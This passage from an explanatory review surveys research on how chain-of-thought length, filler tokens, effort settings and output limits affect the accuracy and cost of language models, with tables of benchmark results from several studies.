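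Wang and Reid's claim that the choice of judge does not affect the split between families holds for the reasoning models. For the non-reasoning models, changing the judge turned a result indistinguishable from zero into a small loss, so the MATH-500 result for those models is unsettled.

To find out what the extra tokens were used for, Wang and Reid had another model label the extra text in each long response, without telling it which response was right. They then compared the pairs that the long response won with those it lost. Restating and elaborating were no more common in the wins, but checking a result was more common in both the DeepSeek family and the independent models. In the DeepSeek family, substituting the answer back into the problem was also more common in the wins. Labels from a second model supported these results, as did two simple analyses of word frequencies.

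Two responses with the same plan therefore don't always have the same content. One may also include a check of its answer, so part of the gain in the exceptional models comes from checking rather than from added length. The evidence is only correlational, since nobody added or removed the checks. The matching also excludes any response that switched from a bad plan to a better one, which may be the most valuable use of extra tokens.

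### Rewriting one solution at two lengths

In the second part of the study, Wang and Reid tried to vary the length of a solution while keeping its content fixed. They tested three Qwen3 models and OLMo-2-7B on eight benchmarks. Each model first solved a problem. For arithmetic, a program turned the solution into a graph in which each point is a calculation, such as 12 + 8 = 20, and each link connects a result to a later step that uses it. Either the model under test or Qwen3-32B then wrote several short and several long versions of the solution.

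Next, they masked the numbers in the rewritten solution so that the model couldn't copy the answer from it. They then placed the solution after the original question, added the words "The answer is" and let the model finish.

In their example, a boy has 6 toys, buys 8, gives away 5 and then doubles what he has left, ending up with 18. The table paraphrases the long version, and # stands for a masked number.

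| | Short version | Long version |
|---|---|---|
| After rewriting | 6 + 8 = 14; 14 − 5 = 9; 9 × 2 = # | He starts with six toys and gets eight more, and six plus eight makes fourteen. Then he gives five away, and fourteen minus five leaves nine. Last, he doubles the count, and nine times two makes #. |
| As the model reads it | # + # = #; # − # = #; # × # = # | He starts with # toys and gets # more, and # plus # makes #. Then he gives # away, and # minus # leaves #. Last, he doubles the count, and # times # makes #. |

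Both versions contain the same three calculations, but masking turns the short one into a row of symbols, while a reader can still follow the story in the long one. When Wang and Reid repeated the test with what they call maximum masking, the advantage of the long versions on four arithmetic benchmarks grew to a median of 3.24 times its earlier size. They take this as a sign that models use the prose and not just the numbers in it, and caution that the size of the effect comes from a stress test. The increase also suggests that some of the advantage in the main experiment comes from the masking.

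Two validators checked whether each rewrite kept the original reasoning. The first was a statistical classifier that worked only for arithmetic and used six features, including the order of the calculations, whether the answer had leaked into the text, and relative length. The second was the judging model from the first part of the study, which agreed with Claude Sonnet on 88.3% of a large sample of GSM8K rewrites.

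The validators were biased toward different lengths. On GSM8K, the classifier accepted 28.8% of Qwen3-32B's short rewrites but only 12.9% of its long ones, while the judging model accepted long ones more readily. Long versions raised GSM8K accuracy by 2.1 to 6.9 points when the classifier selected the rewrites, but their effect ranged from a loss of 1.9 points to a gain of 2.7 when the judge did. Gains were typically 1 to 4 points with the judge and three to four times as large with the classifier.

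Wang and Reid report that length helped in 25 of 32 combinations of model and benchmark under at least one validator. This count is generous because most of the arithmetic combinations had two chances to come out positive. Under the judge alone, length helped in 20. Results were much less uniform outside arithmetic. Long versions improved all four models' accuracy at joining letters from several words, by up to 27.6 points. On a task about whether a coin ends up heads or tails, they raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 16.4 points but lowered Qwen3-30B-A3B's by 20.6.

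The gain also depended on which model did the rewriting. OLMo gained 0.6 points on GSM8K from its own long versions and 4.1 points from Qwen3-32B's. The difference could come from better prose or from length, since Qwen3-32B's long versions were typically 17% to 45% longer than OLMo's.

### Padding a short solution with filler

In another experiment, without masking, Wang and Reid had Qwen3-32B rewrite correct solutions to GSM8K problems at four lengths, with averages ranging from 19 to 285 words. Six models then read a solution with its final step removed and gave the answer.

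Most of the benefit came from the shortest version. Compared with answering directly, a 19-word solution raised accuracy by 5 to 73 points, depending on the model. Lengthening the solution to 285 words added 33 points for Mistral-7B, which had scored 48% with the short version, but only 2 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which had already reached 97%. The additional 266 words are about 355 tokens, or roughly 11 tokens per point gained for Mistral-7B and 180 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. These figures are better than real use would produce, because the models were given a correct solution instead of having to find one.

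The experiment also included filler, in this case fluent text with no reasoning in it, which padded the shortest solution. Wang and Reid describe the padded version as matching the longest one, but it averaged about 119 words, so the fair comparison is with a genuine solution of about 139 words. The differences in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

| Model | Padded solution minus short solution | 139-word solution minus padded solution |
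|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | +4.9 | +24.7 |
| Phi-3-mini | +1.1 | +11.7 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | −2.1 | +5.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | +1.0 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | −2.5 | +7.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | −1.1 | +2.1 |

Padding improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount only for Mistral, and significantly reduced it for the two larger Qwen models. Real explanation of about the same length led to higher accuracy than padding in all six models. If extra runs through the network were enough to raise accuracy, padding should have worked about as well.

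Two smaller tests support the same conclusion. Wang and Reid compressed models' own solutions from about 300 words to 27 and found no detectable loss of accuracy on 300 questions, although a sample of that size could miss a loss of a point or two. When they replaced one correct step with a wrong one, accuracy fell by 5 to 20 points on GSM8K. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require some general knowledge, models scored 9 to 34 points lower with a solution containing a wrong step than with no solution. Long solutions also lowered accuracy on StrategyQA for two of the four models tested, by about 4 points each.

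These results conflict with an influential earlier paper, *The Impact of Reasoning Step Length on Large Language Models* (Jin, Yu and colleagues, 2024). The paper found that lengthening the reasoning in the worked examples before a question raised accuracy considerably, even when the longer steps added no new information. Incorrect reasoning could also help if it was long enough, which seems to favour the computation hypothesis.

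The two studies changed different things, however. A worked example shows a model how to respond, so a longer one can lead it to solve the new question more carefully. A wrong example may still teach a useful format, whereas a wrong step in the solution to the question itself directly affects the answer. Wang and Reid also point out that Jin and colleagues lengthened the examples with phrases about rereading the question and verifying the result. In Wang and Reid's own study, checking was the kind of extra text associated with correct answers. The 2024 gains may well be real, but they don't show that length caused them.

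### Hidden computation in large models

Until recently, filler did not seem to help ordinary language models. Pfau and colleagues note that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than when they answered directly. In 2024, Goyal and colleagues improved performance by including special pause tokens throughout a model's training, but got mixed results when they added the tokens only at the end of training.

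Larger and newer models, unlike earlier ones, can benefit from filler text. Ryan Greenblatt reported in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025) that Claude Opus 4.5 went from 45% to 51% on fairly easy competition mathematics when a meaningless sequence of counting numbers came before its answer. The model had no special training for this and could not write out any reasoning.

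Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, examined what happens inside two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, when filler separates a question from its answer. The filler was dots, numbers or letters of the alphabet. On small systems of equations, it raised accuracy from 31% to 61% for DeepSeek V3 and from 18% to 36% for Kimi K2. The gains were smaller when the models had to add two remembered facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon: DeepSeek V3 rose from 21% to 24% and Kimi K2 from 27% to 36%. Filler placed before the question had no effect, as one would expect if the models use the filler after a question to work on it.

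To check this, the researchers ran the model's internal numbers at each dot through its final output step, which shows the word or number they are closest to. When the question asked for the sum of two facts, the first fact appeared at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the total just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both facts were often present but the total was missing.

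These values could have been a by-product that the model never used, so Brauer and colleagues took the stored record for the dots from one problem and inserted it into another. In a task that added one fact to a given number, the first problem's answer rose from 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of likely tokens, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. At least some of the calculation therefore takes place at the dots.

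When the model wrote out its reasoning, each intermediate result appeared just before the model wrote it down. With dots, the results were spread over the available positions and appeared in the same order through the layers as when the model answered in one pass. This fits Pfau and colleagues' argument that a dot, unlike a written step, carries no result forward. Brauer and colleagues made this comparison by eye on one kind of problem, so it is suggestive at most.

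Filler does not help every model. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models with a count to 100 in front of the answer:

| Model | Multi-step arithmetic | Four-digit multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
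| GLM-5 | 11.9% → 13.4% | 42.2% → 39.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% → 9.7% | 69.6% → 69.2% |

The choice of filler also mattered. When the filler was a list of animals or fruits, Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy on multiplication fell from about 90% to almost zero, because the model stopped using the short answer format and produced long outputs.

Some of the gains may not come from working on the question. In one test, Baherwani and colleagues blocked Qwen3-235B's filler tokens from using any of the text before them, including the question, and the filler still improved the model's multiplication. Since the filler could not have done any of the calculation for a given problem, they suggest that it changed how the model distributed its attention or treated positions in the text. Brauer and colleagues' transplants rule out this kind of explanation for their own tasks, but a gain from filler does not by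 itself prove hidden calculation.

These findings don't overturn Wang and Reid's result, because the experiments used filler differently. Wang and Reid added filler to a solution that already contained most of the calculation, and their models had at most 32 billion parameters. The newer studies used filler without a written solution, and they tested DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, which have 671 billion and a trillion parameters. Neither content nor extra computation alone can explain the results, since dots help despite having no content, but real steps help much more than padding.

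Written steps are still better value than filler for someone paying by the token. Baherwani and colleagues found that the gains from filler were small compared with those from an explicit chain of thought on the same problems. Filler's main attraction is that it can go in the prompt, where it is charged at the lower input price. At GPT-5.4 mini's prices, for example, 300 filler tokens would cost as much as 50 output tokens. However, a gain from filler on one model and task may not carry over to another.

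## Giving reasoning models more room to think

Wang and Reid found that lengthening a solution without changing its plan usually adds little accuracy. With more room, a reasoning model can also try a second approach, detect a misreading or finish a long calculation. Experiments that change how much a model reasons overall therefore find much larger effects, mostly gains but some losses.

### Thinking on and off

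Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, switched thinking on and off in Qwen3-4B and left everything else the same. On four sets of mathematics problems, the model averaged 77.1% with thinking on and 53.0% with it off. It used 8,728 tokens per response with thinking on and 1,943 with it off, so each point cost

(8,728 − 1,943) / (77.1 − 53.0) = 6,785 / 24.1, or about 281 tokens per question.

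One more correct answer therefore took about 28,000 tokens. Zeng and colleagues estimate that this small model costs $0.10 per million output tokens to run, so the extra answer costs less than a third of a cent.

| Test | Questions | Thinking on | Thinking off | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition problems) | 30 | 60.0% | 20.0% | 40.0 |
| AMC (easier competition problems) | 83 | 84.3% | 57.8% | 26.5 |
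| OlympiadBench | 675 | 68.4% | 49.0% | 19.4 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 95.8% | 85.0% | 10.8 |

The average gives all four tests equal weight, so 30 AIME questions count as much as 675 from OlympiadBench. If every question counted equally, the gain would be about 17 points.

With thinking off, the model still showed plenty of working in its 1,943-token responses, so the comparison is between a lot of reasoning and a moderate amount, not direct answers. The model may also be unusually weak with thinking off. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which is the same size but has no thinking mode, scored 71.8% with 3,573 tokens. Compared with that model, thinking adds only 5.3 points and uses 5,155 more tokens, or about 970 tokens per point.

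The gain can also disappear on easy problems. *When2Think* (Shim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared a small reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen, with an ordinary mathematics model from the same family. Each model had three attempts at a question, which counted as solved if any attempt was right. On the 2024 AIME, the reasoning model solved 46.0% of the problems using 14,195 tokens per response, while the ordinary model solved 22.7% using 1,057. On GSM-Plus, a set of grade-school problems, the reasoning model solved fewer problems (79.4% against 84.3%) despite using more tokens (590 against 360). The two models had different training, so the comparison is less clean than turning reasoning on and off in a single model.

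### Six models on tighter budgets

Zeng and colleagues also let six other models reason for up to 256,000 tokens, effectively no limit, and then calculated how the models would have scored with smaller budgets. The table shows accuracy over the same four tests, this time with every question counting equally.

| Model | Average tokens, no limit | No limit | 32K | 16K | 8K | 4K | 2K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
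| Qwen3.6-Plus | 18,099 | 92.2% | 80.0% | 55.9% | 38.5% | 21.0% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4,844 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 90.4% | 73.8% | 58.6% | 31.1% |
| Hunyuan 3 | 12,384 | 89.6% | 81.5% | 70.7% | 60.6% | 46.3% | 35.7% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 8,619 | 89.4% | 88.0% | 77.3% | 60.2% | 42.8% | 27.7% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 12,125 | 89.0% | 86.1% | 71.7% | 49.6% | 28.3% | 10.6% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 13,907 | 87.3% | 80.2% | 71.7% | 63.2% | 53.4% | 40.9% |

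Qwen3.6-Plus is the most accurate model with no token limit and the least accurate at 16,000 tokens and below. Gemini 3 Flash scores almost as high with about a quarter of the tokens, and loses only one point when limited to 16,000. Average length only partly explains accuracy under a limit. Step-3.5-Flash writes more than GLM-4.5-Air on average but scores almost four times as high at 2,000 tokens, because it keeps its responses short on easier problems, using 4,502 tokens per problem on MATH-500 compared with 31,432 on AIME.

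Zeng and colleagues simulated these budgets by marking a response wrong if it ran past the budget and keeping the original result otherwise. Each figure is the share of responses that were both correct and short enough, so it cannot rise as the budget shrinks. A model that knew its budget might have planned a shorter solution, so the table shows how much room these models used, which may be more than they needed.

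### Effort settings on current models

Most users of commercial models set an effort level instead of a number of tokens. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent firm that combines several benchmarks into an "Intelligence Index", tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. At maximum effort, the model used 27,000 output tokens per task. Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score with 78,000 tokens and cost $7.63 per task, compared with $3.26 for GPT-6 Astra.

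The scores on Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* page are on a different scale from the September ones, since the same model at the same setting has moved from 53 to 57. They show how much each level adds:

| Effort | Index score | Gain over the level below |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | |
| Medium | 52 | 9 |
| High | 55 | 3 |
| Xhigh | 55 | 0 |
| Max | 57 | 2 |

According to Artificial Analysis, a task costs $1.42 and takes 3.6 minutes on low, and costs $6.24 and takes 22.2 minutes on max. The price per token is the same at both levels, so max costs more because it uses more tokens. Moving from low to max adds 14 index points for $4.82 and nearly 19 minutes more per task, and nine of those points come from the first step up from low.

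More effort can even lower the total cost when a task takes many model calls. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like environments whose rules a model has to discover by acting in them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores and costs for two versions of the program that runs the model. The standard version carries forward only the notes the model saves, while the other also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests.

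| Effort | Standard version | With reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Xhigh | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

In the standard version, max effort cost about half as much as no reasoning and scored 27.5 points higher, presumably because the model wasted fewer moves. But low effort did much worse than no reasoning. With its reasoning preserved, the model scored over 96% at every effort level.

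Counting tasks provide the strongest recent evidence that length itself extends what a model can do. Liu (2026), in *Seeing vs. Counting*, asked Gemini models for exact counts of structures in a drawing, such as the paths between two points on a grid. Models failed more often as the correct number grew. With ten times as many thinking tokens, they could handle answers about a thousand times as large before their accuracy fell below 50%. The gain has limits, which may come from the difficulty of tracking exact values in text.

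### Chosen, requested and forced lengths

People who claim that longer reasoning helps or hurts often confuse three reasons its length varies. Length can vary by itself when a model answers the same question several times under one setting. A user can ask for more or less reasoning through an effort level or an instruction. A program can also force a change in length by stopping the model early or preventing it from stopping.

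When a model chooses how long to reason, its longer responses are usually less accurate. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025), the shortest of several responses to a mathematics question was more accurate than a random one by 2.2 to 15.7 points on average, depending on the model. The longest was less accurate by 5.4 to 18.8 points across all benchmarks. As with the comparisons in the previous section, these gaps do not show that the model would have done better by stopping sooner.

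When researchers request different reasoning lengths, the model answers every question at each length, which makes the comparison fairer. The results by effort level compare lengths this way, and so, in part, does a check that Zeng and colleagues ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro. When instructed to think for at most 2,048 tokens, the model scored 54.4% and used 1,586 tokens on average. With a budget of about 8,000, it scored 88.0% and used 2,581. That is only about 30 extra tokens per percentage point gained, but the smaller budget may have cut off many responses. On AIME, responses under that budget averaged 2,020 tokens, just under the limit, and only 10% were correct.

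*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes budget forcing, a simple way to control how long a model reasons. A reasoning model normally marks the end of its thinking with a special token and then writes its answer. A program can shorten the reasoning by inserting that token early, or lengthen it by blocking the token and adding the word "Wait", so the model continues. With budget forcing, s1-32B became more accurate when it reasoned longer.

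Forced continuation makes a model keep reasoning when it was ready to answer. The model may then catch an error, or it may reopen a question it had already settled. Zeng and colleagues give an example in which the model wrote "Wait" on its own. An early "Wait" led it to notice that it had misread the problem, while a late one made it doubt a step it had already confirmed and added 700 tokens. This is a single response, but it shows why the effect of one more "Wait" depends on when it comes. Raising the effort level instead lets the model plan for longer reasoning from the start.

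### Why accuracy can rise and then fall

In *When More Is Less*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that accuracy first rises and then falls as a chain of thought gets longer. Their cleanest evidence comes from small GPT-2 models that they trained to add up lists of numbers. For 1+2+3+4+5+6+7, which requires six additions, a model can do one addition per step and take six steps, or do three per step and take two. After each step, it writes the result and copies out the remaining numbers. The models have learned to follow a label in the prompt that specifies how many additions to do per step, and therefore how long the reasoning should be.

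For sums with 24 additions, accuracy was 96% with five steps, 95% with six, 94% with eight, 89% with twelve and 68% with 24. Very short chains also did badly, because each step contained too many additions. The best length was in between and increased with the number of additions.

Wu and colleagues explain the curve with a formula for the accuracy of a chain with N steps:

A(N) = α × [(1 − σ(T)) × (1 − E(N, M, T))]ᴺ

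T is the number of additions in the whole problem, M is the model's capability (roughly how large a sub-problem it can solve in one step), and α is a constant. At each step, the model can set up the wrong sub-problem, with probability σ, or set up the right one but get the wrong result, with probability E. It must get both right at every step, so the formula raises the chance of success at each step to the power N.

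In the simplest version, σ is T/C, where C is another constant, and E is T/(N × M). Dividing the problem into more steps lowers E, because each step is smaller. But the model has to get more steps right, and σ does not shrink as N grows. Adding steps therefore improves accuracy when there are few and reduces it when there are many.

To illustrate the two effects with invented numbers, suppose a problem has 24 additions, α is 1, and each of two models sets up the wrong sub-problem 1% of the time.

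| | One step of 24 additions | Four steps of 6 | 24 steps of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model: wrong result per step | 60% | 4% | 0.5% |
| Weaker model: final accuracy | 39.6% | 81.6% | 69.7% |
| Stronger model: wrong result per step | 3% | 0.3% | 0.05% |
| Stronger model: final accuracy | 96.0% | 94.9% | 77.6% |

With four steps, for example, the weaker model's accuracy is (0.99 × 0.96)⁴, or 81.6%. The stronger model has little to gain from dividing the problem, so it does best with a single step. In general, the formula predicts that the best length grows with difficulty and shrinks with capability. It also predicts that harder problems need larger steps as well as more of them.

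Wu and colleagues looked for the same pattern in Qwen2.5 models, using 60 solutions of varied length to each of 30 questions from the hardest level of MATH. The best length fell from 14 steps for the 1.5-billion-parameter model to 4 for the 72-billion-parameter model. In a separate set of 100 questions, the smallest model's best length tended to be longer on questions that were harder for it (a correlation of 0.57). *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025) also found that the best length rose with difficulty in three small Qwen2.5 models, from GSM8K up to the harder levels of MATH.

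The evidence from real models is weaker than that from the sums. The 72-billion-parameter model was up to 40 points more accurate at the best length than at the longest, but Wu and colleagues chose the best length using the same solutions they used to measure that gap. The longest solutions may also include many attempts that had already gone wrong. The researchers measured length in steps, not tokens, so a four-step solution could still contain a lot of text.

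The formula also assumes that one error ruins the chain, whereas reasoning models often go back and fix mistakes. Wu and colleagues also trained a small model on sums that included errors followed by corrections. The best chain length fell from five steps to two for 24 additions, and from ten to five for 40. Learning to correct errors therefore let the model take larger steps and didn't make long chains more useful. It is much less clear whether the same holds for a large reasoning model, which can abandon a whole approach.

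Other studies suggest that no single reasoning length is best across a real problem set. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) derives a best length from a different theory, but found none that suited all AIME problems. The hardest group had no clear optimum, although accuracy could still fall with more reasoning. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B with a reward for shorter responses. Accuracy improved on questions that the original model had answered correctly 25% to 50% of the time, and changed little on the hardest questions. Because the training itself shortened the responses, this is better evidence that excess length reduced accuracy than a comparison of responses whose lengths the model chose. However, the training may also have changed the model's behavior in other ways.

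### Tasks where longer reasoning did worse

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) set out to build tasks on which more reasoning lowers accuracy. They tested nine models from 2025: three of Anthropic's Claude models, three of OpenAI's o-series models, and the open-weight Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.

The researchers varied reasoning length in two ways. First, they requested different lengths. They gave Claude and the open-weight models a maximum number of reasoning tokens and phrases such as "think harder", and used the low, medium and high settings for OpenAI's models. The models wrote more when asked for more, but the relationship between requested and actual length was modest. Second, they let the models choose the length. They mentioned no budget, collected five responses to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest.

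| Task | What the model has to do | Requested length | Chosen length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading Math | Count two objects in a prompt padded with irrelevant probabilities | Claude Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% to 85–90%; o3 was stable | Opus 4 fell similarly; R1 fell from 70% to 30% with five distractions |
| Misleading Python | Count two objects in a prompt padded with irrelevant code | Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% to about 80%; o3 improved; R1 changed little | Opus 4 fell by less; R1 was stable |
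| Grades without examples | Predict a student's grade from study hours, sleep, stress and other habits | Claude Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4 and o3-mini got worse; Qwen3-32B improved | Only Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini clearly got worse |
| Grades with examples | Make the same prediction after seeing 8 or 16 other students | Mostly flat | Mostly flat |
| Zebra Puzzles | Work out from clues who has which property, in grids from 5×5 to 8×8 | Mixed; Opus 4 rose, fell and recovered | Opus 4, o3 and R1 all fell |

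In a typical question from the first task, you have an apple and an orange, you are given some statements about probabilities, and you have to say how many fruits you have. The answer is always 2. Opus 4 got this right almost every time without extended reasoning. When given more room to reason, it tried to use the irrelevant numbers, and sometimes returned to them after considering the simple answer.

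In a variant, the question resembled a famous puzzle. One version included the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, but the task was to say how many rooms there were. Opus 4 and R1 often treated the question as the puzzle, applied its complicated solution and did worse with more reasoning.

The grades task shows a related problem. Study hours predicted the real grades best by far, with a correlation of 0.73. As its reasoning grew longer, Opus 4 gave less weight to study hours and more to sleep and stress, which sound plausible but predict much less. Giving the model examples of other students largely corrected this.

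Gema and colleagues conclude from the Zebra Puzzles that models are more prone to overthinking when they choose how long to reason. But again, the pattern could arise because models write more when an attempt goes wrong, even if the extra reasoning does no harm. R1's 40-point drop on Misleading Math likewise appeared only when the model chose the length. Opus 4's losses on the two counting tasks are stronger evidence, since they also appeared when the researchers changed how much reasoning they requested.

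The models stayed highly accurate with longer reasoning on the ordinary arithmetic benchmarks GSM8K, MultiArith and ASDiv, and on GSM-IC, which adds irrelevant sentences to word problems. Gema and colleagues designed their tasks to expose failures, so their results show that longer reasoning can do harm but not how often it does so in normal use.

There seems to be no published rerun of these five tasks on 2026 models, so it is unknown whether the decline persists. Related problems do persist. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) studies newer reasoning models and distinguishes verbose overthinking, which wastes tokens but leaves the answer unchanged, from harmful overthinking, which turns a right answer into a wrong one. GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 model, also scored lower at low reasoning effort (17.5%) than with no reasoning (35.2%), although it scored above 35.2% at higher settings.

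### Setting an effort level

An effort level requests a certain amount of writing from a model, but the length of its responses still varies within that level. So the higher error rate in a model's longer responses doesn't justify lowering the level, which would also shorten responses to hard questions that may need the length. Comparing two levels on the same questions is a better test of whether to lower it.

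The evidence favours medium or high effort for competition mathematics and other long problems. Simple questions buried in irrelevant material are worth testing at low effort as well, because Opus 4 lost accuracy on them. GPT-6 Astra gained only two index points above high, so the top settings make most sense where an error would have serious consequences.

A user can test this on a few hundred of their own questions, recording tokens, cost and cut-off responses at each level. A test that size can reveal a loss of 10 or 20 points, like Opus 4's, but it is too small to show whether the next level up adds a point or two.

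## Answering under a fixed output limit

More reasoning can help only if the model finishes its answer within the output limit. A reasoning model's limit covers both the reasoning and the answer, so a long chain of thought can use it up before the answer appears. The response then counts as a failure, even if the model could have answered the question briefly.

### How many chains have to finish

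Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, describe this loss with a formula for accuracy at a limit of b tokens:

Acc(b) = α_c F(b) + α_t (1 − F(b))

F(b) is the share of chains of thought that finish within b tokens, α_c is the accuracy of the finished responses, and α_t is the accuracy of the cut-off ones. α_t can be above zero because unfinished reasoning sometimes already contains the right number, which the scoring program extracts.

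Suppose finished reasoning chains are right 90% of the time, cut-off chains 10%, and direct answers 70%. If half the chains finish, reasoning is right only 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 50% of the time. If a fraction F of the chains finish, its accuracy is 0.1 + 0.8 × F, which matches the 0.7 of direct answers when F is 0.75. Reasoning is therefore more accurate only when more than 75% of chains finish, even though a finished chain is 20 points more accurate than a direct answer.

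The formula is true by definition, as Nie and colleagues acknowledge. It can predict accuracy at a different token limit only if the two accuracies stay about the same when the limit changes. On five BIG-Bench Hard tasks, measurements at 512 tokens predicted accuracy at 2,048 to within 0.8 points. On MATH-500, a prediction from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens was wrong by about 12 points, because cut-off responses got further in their reasoning at the higher limit and their accuracy rose from 17.8% to 36.5%.

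### Results by limit and task

Nie and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B with thinking on and off under the same limits:

| Test | Limit in tokens | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 256 | 18.0% | 87.5% |
| GSM8K | 512 | 56.9% | 93.1% |
| MATH-500 | 2,048 | 54.8% | 68.4% |
| MATH-500 | 4,096 | 71.0% | 68.6% |
| Five BIG-Bench Hard tasks | 256 | 16.6% | 49.9% |
| Five BIG-Bench Hard tasks | 512 | 45.8% | 66.4% |
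| Five BIG-Bench Hard tasks | 1,024 | 73.6% | 75.1% |
| Five BIG-Bench Hard tasks | 2,048 | 86.0% | 75.1% |

On GSM8K with a 512-token limit, 37.4% of the reasoning chains finished. Answers were right 99.0% of the time when the chain finished and 31.8% of the time when it was cut off. At those accuracy rates, about 91% of chains would have had to finish for accuracy with thinking on to match the 93.1% reached with thinking off. Thinking matched that accuracy at a limit of 2,048 tokens, where about 93% of chains finished, but it used 744 tokens per question, compared with 153 with thinking off.

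The 153 tokens include some working, so, as with Qwen3-4B in the previous section, this is not a comparison with direct answers.

On MATH-500 with a 4,096-token limit, the 2.4-point lead with thinking on is uncertain. A second run of the 2,048-token test, on different hardware, gave 44.0% with thinking on instead of 54.8%, so a difference of two or three points could easily be due to variation between runs. At 2,048 tokens, thinking off scored higher in both runs.

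Some tasks need a much higher token limit than others before thinking improves accuracy. When the model had to track three objects through a series of swaps, it scored 0.8% with thinking and 88.8% without it at a limit of 256 tokens. At 2,048 tokens, it scored 99.2% with thinking and 94.8% without it. On questions about dates, accuracy was 16 points higher with thinking at 1,024 tokens and 30 points higher at 2,048. On questions about what caused an event, accuracy was still 3.7 points lower with thinking at 2,048 tokens.

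Nie and colleagues also claim that larger models lose more accuracy from thinking under a tight limit, but the longer reasoning chains of the newer generation explain the pattern better than size does. At 512 tokens on GSM8K, Qwen3.5-27B scored 95.5% with thinking off and 18.4% with it on, a gap of 77 points, compared with 36 for the older Qwen3-8B. Qwen3.5-9B, which is almost the same size as Qwen3-8B, had a gap of 78 points, while Qwen3-32B had a gap of only 38 in a smaller test.

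### Separate budgets for reasoning and answer

Nie and colleagues propose giving the reasoning and the answer separate token limits. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B first tries each problem with thinking off and a limit of 512 tokens. If that response finishes, its answer is kept. Otherwise, the model gets up to 4,096 tokens to think. If the reasoning is still unfinished, the program gives it back to the model with thinking off and allows up to 512 more tokens for an answer.

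This procedure scored 78.8%, compared with 72.4% for the same procedure without the separate answering step. It used 2,645 output tokens per problem, and rereading the unfinished reasoning added about 1,286 input tokens. Answering each problem five times with thinking off and taking the most common answer scored 76.6% with 2,685 output tokens, which was not a statistically significant difference from the first method. Combining the two methods scored 83.6% with 3,499 output tokens. The combination used the most common answer when at least three of the five agreed, and the answer from the separate answering step otherwise.

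Answering from unfinished reasoning can be less accurate than answering without thinking. On GSM8K, Nie and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B 256 tokens to think, then up to 256 more to answer with thinking off. It scored 67.6%, compared with 87.0% when it had only 256 tokens with thinking off. The two stages together averaged 263 tokens, so the model must have written little more than a number at the end instead of working through the problem again.

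They also tried reserving half of a 512-token limit for the answer, and accuracy stayed at 56.0%. They conclude that short chains are poor and that losing the answer is not the main problem. This test is weak evidence for that, because the average length and the share of responses reaching the limit were also identical with and without the reservation. Both should have changed if the reservation had stopped the reasoning at 256 tokens.

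Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026), in *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence*, got a very different result by ending the reasoning early and then letting the model answer. They tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with as few as 256 thinking tokens, within an overall limit of 10,000. With 256, the model kept at least 95% of the accuracy it had without the thinking limit on both GSM8K and MATH-500. The answer could contain further working, so this doesn't mean that the model solved the problems in 256 tokens. The scores also look doubtful, because the model got 62.5% on MATH-500 and 59.5% on the much harder AIME. This suggests that the program extracting the answers missed some correct ones on MATH-500.

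### Cutting code and prose short

Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Chains*, tested whether the form of the reasoning matters when a model has too few tokens to complete it. They told GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 to reason only in executable code, only in comments (plain-language notes in a program that the computer ignores), in both, or not at all. A fifth condition was an ordinary chain of thought. They measured how many tokens each model used in each condition without a limit, then allowed 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of that number on AIME problems.

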